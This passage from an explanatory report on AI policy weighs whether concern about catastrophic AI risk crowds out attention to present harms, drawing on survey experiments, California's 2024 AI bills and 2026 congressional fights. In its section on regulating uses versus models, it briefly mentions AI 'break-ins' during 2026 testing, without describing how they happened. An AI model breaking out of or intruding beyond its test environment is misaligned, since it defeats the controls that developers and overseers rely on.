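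The companies' own warnings are harder to judge. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding something, so the warning does not prove sincere alarm. But a prospectus is an odd place to use such a warning as marketing, because its readers are deciding whether to buy shares. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company was reportedly raising at least $30 billion privately at the same time.

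Self-interest explains which regulations AI companies support better than it explains their warnings. Anthropic supported SB 53, which required much of what the company already did, and OpenAI backed the Senate talks that critics expected to produce the softest law. Legislators have good reason to be skeptical of a company's advice on how to regulate it, and they should be equally skeptical when Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls the risks overblown. But if they disregard every witness with a stake in the outcome, they will have less evidence to go on.

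### Does concern about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, that tested whether such narratives distract the public. There were 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

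The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The matching rating for immediate harms rose rather than fell, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be chance. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Participants in that experiment rated only one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome. In the third and largest experiment, where everyone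 rated all the statements, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The distraction effect may exist on this one measure, but it did not replicate in the third experiment.

Hoes and Gilardi did not advocate the existential view. Their abstract calls that narrative "largely speculative", and Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes that announcement and argues that concern about one AI harm usually strengthens concern about others. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that near-term harms such as job loss and damage to mental health raise concern about AI. They think campaigns built on extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. If they are right,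 talk of extinction competes only weakly for the public's attention.

A survey respondent can rate both risks nine out of ten, but a legislative committee that spends its only free morning on one cannot spend it on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as if they were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

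California's 2024 session offers some evidence about legislators themselves. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) says that he signed 17 bills on generative AI in 30 days, then lists 18. By their descriptions, 14 of the 18 address present harms or give people information they could use against them:

- four on sexual images, including AI-generated images of children;
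- three on election deepfakes and political advertising;
- two on digital replicas of performers;
- two on AI in health care and health insurance;
- two on disclosing training data and identifying AI-generated content;
- one on personal data held in AI systems.

The other four define AI in state law, add AI literacy to the school curriculum, set up a working group on AI in education, and regulate the state's own use of AI. The last of these, SB 896, also requires a study of AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. In the month when Newsom vetoed the main bill on catastrophic risk, he signed 14 bills on present harms and one that required some research on catastrophic risk. National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* (2024) predicted that the 18 would have a more lasting impact than the bill that got all the attention.

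This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SB 1047 used up the legislature's capacity to deal with AI. The bill may still have displaced other AI legislation, since nobody knows what the legislature would have passed without it. A count of laws is also a crude measure of protection. For example, a federal judge soon blocked enforcement of one of the laws on political deepfakes, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*.

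None of the 18 bills deals with discrimination in hiring or lending, although Wiener had told Lofgren that the legislature was considering a bill on discrimination by automated decision tools. That bill is the first place to look for evidence of crowding out, which would mean that staff, hearing time or votes went to SB 1047 instead. But failure by itself proves little, since only 90 of the 694 AI bills that MultiState was tracking in 45 states that year had become law. Some of the companies that fought SB 1047 also opposed bills on present harms, and their opposition is a simpler explanation for a bill's failure than distraction.

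The situation in Congress looks similar. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026, Cruz blocked Marsha Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes. This was around the time that the Republican objection stopped Warner's safety bill. Both bills were stopped, so neither kind of rule crowded out the other that week. The strongest evidence for crowding out is still the EU code of practice, which kept weapons on its compulsory list and dropped discrimination, though the drafters gave other reasons for this.

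None of this measures how lawmakers spend their time. A researcher could do so by counting hearing hours, staff assignments and amendments before and after a bill on catastrophic risk appears. "Present harms first" is a reasonable priority for a legislator who has time for only one more issue. If it also means that worry about catastrophe has kept lawmakers from passing laws for victims of present harms, that claim remains mostly unsupported until someone does the counting.

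### Uses or models

The argument for regulating uses instead of models is stronger than any of the four claims about speculation, because it allows that the danger may be real. Regulating uses works well for an employer with a biased hiring tool but badly against someone attacking a power grid. The break-ins of 2026 are a further problem for this approach because they happened during tests, before there was any customer whose conduct a law on uses could govern. The law could count testing as a use, but it would then be regulating developers after all.

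California had never strictly followed the principle that AI rules should depend on where a system is deployed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 partly because it took no account of this. But two of the laws he signed that month require developers to publish information about their training data and to build tools for identifying AI-generated content, however their customers use the systems.
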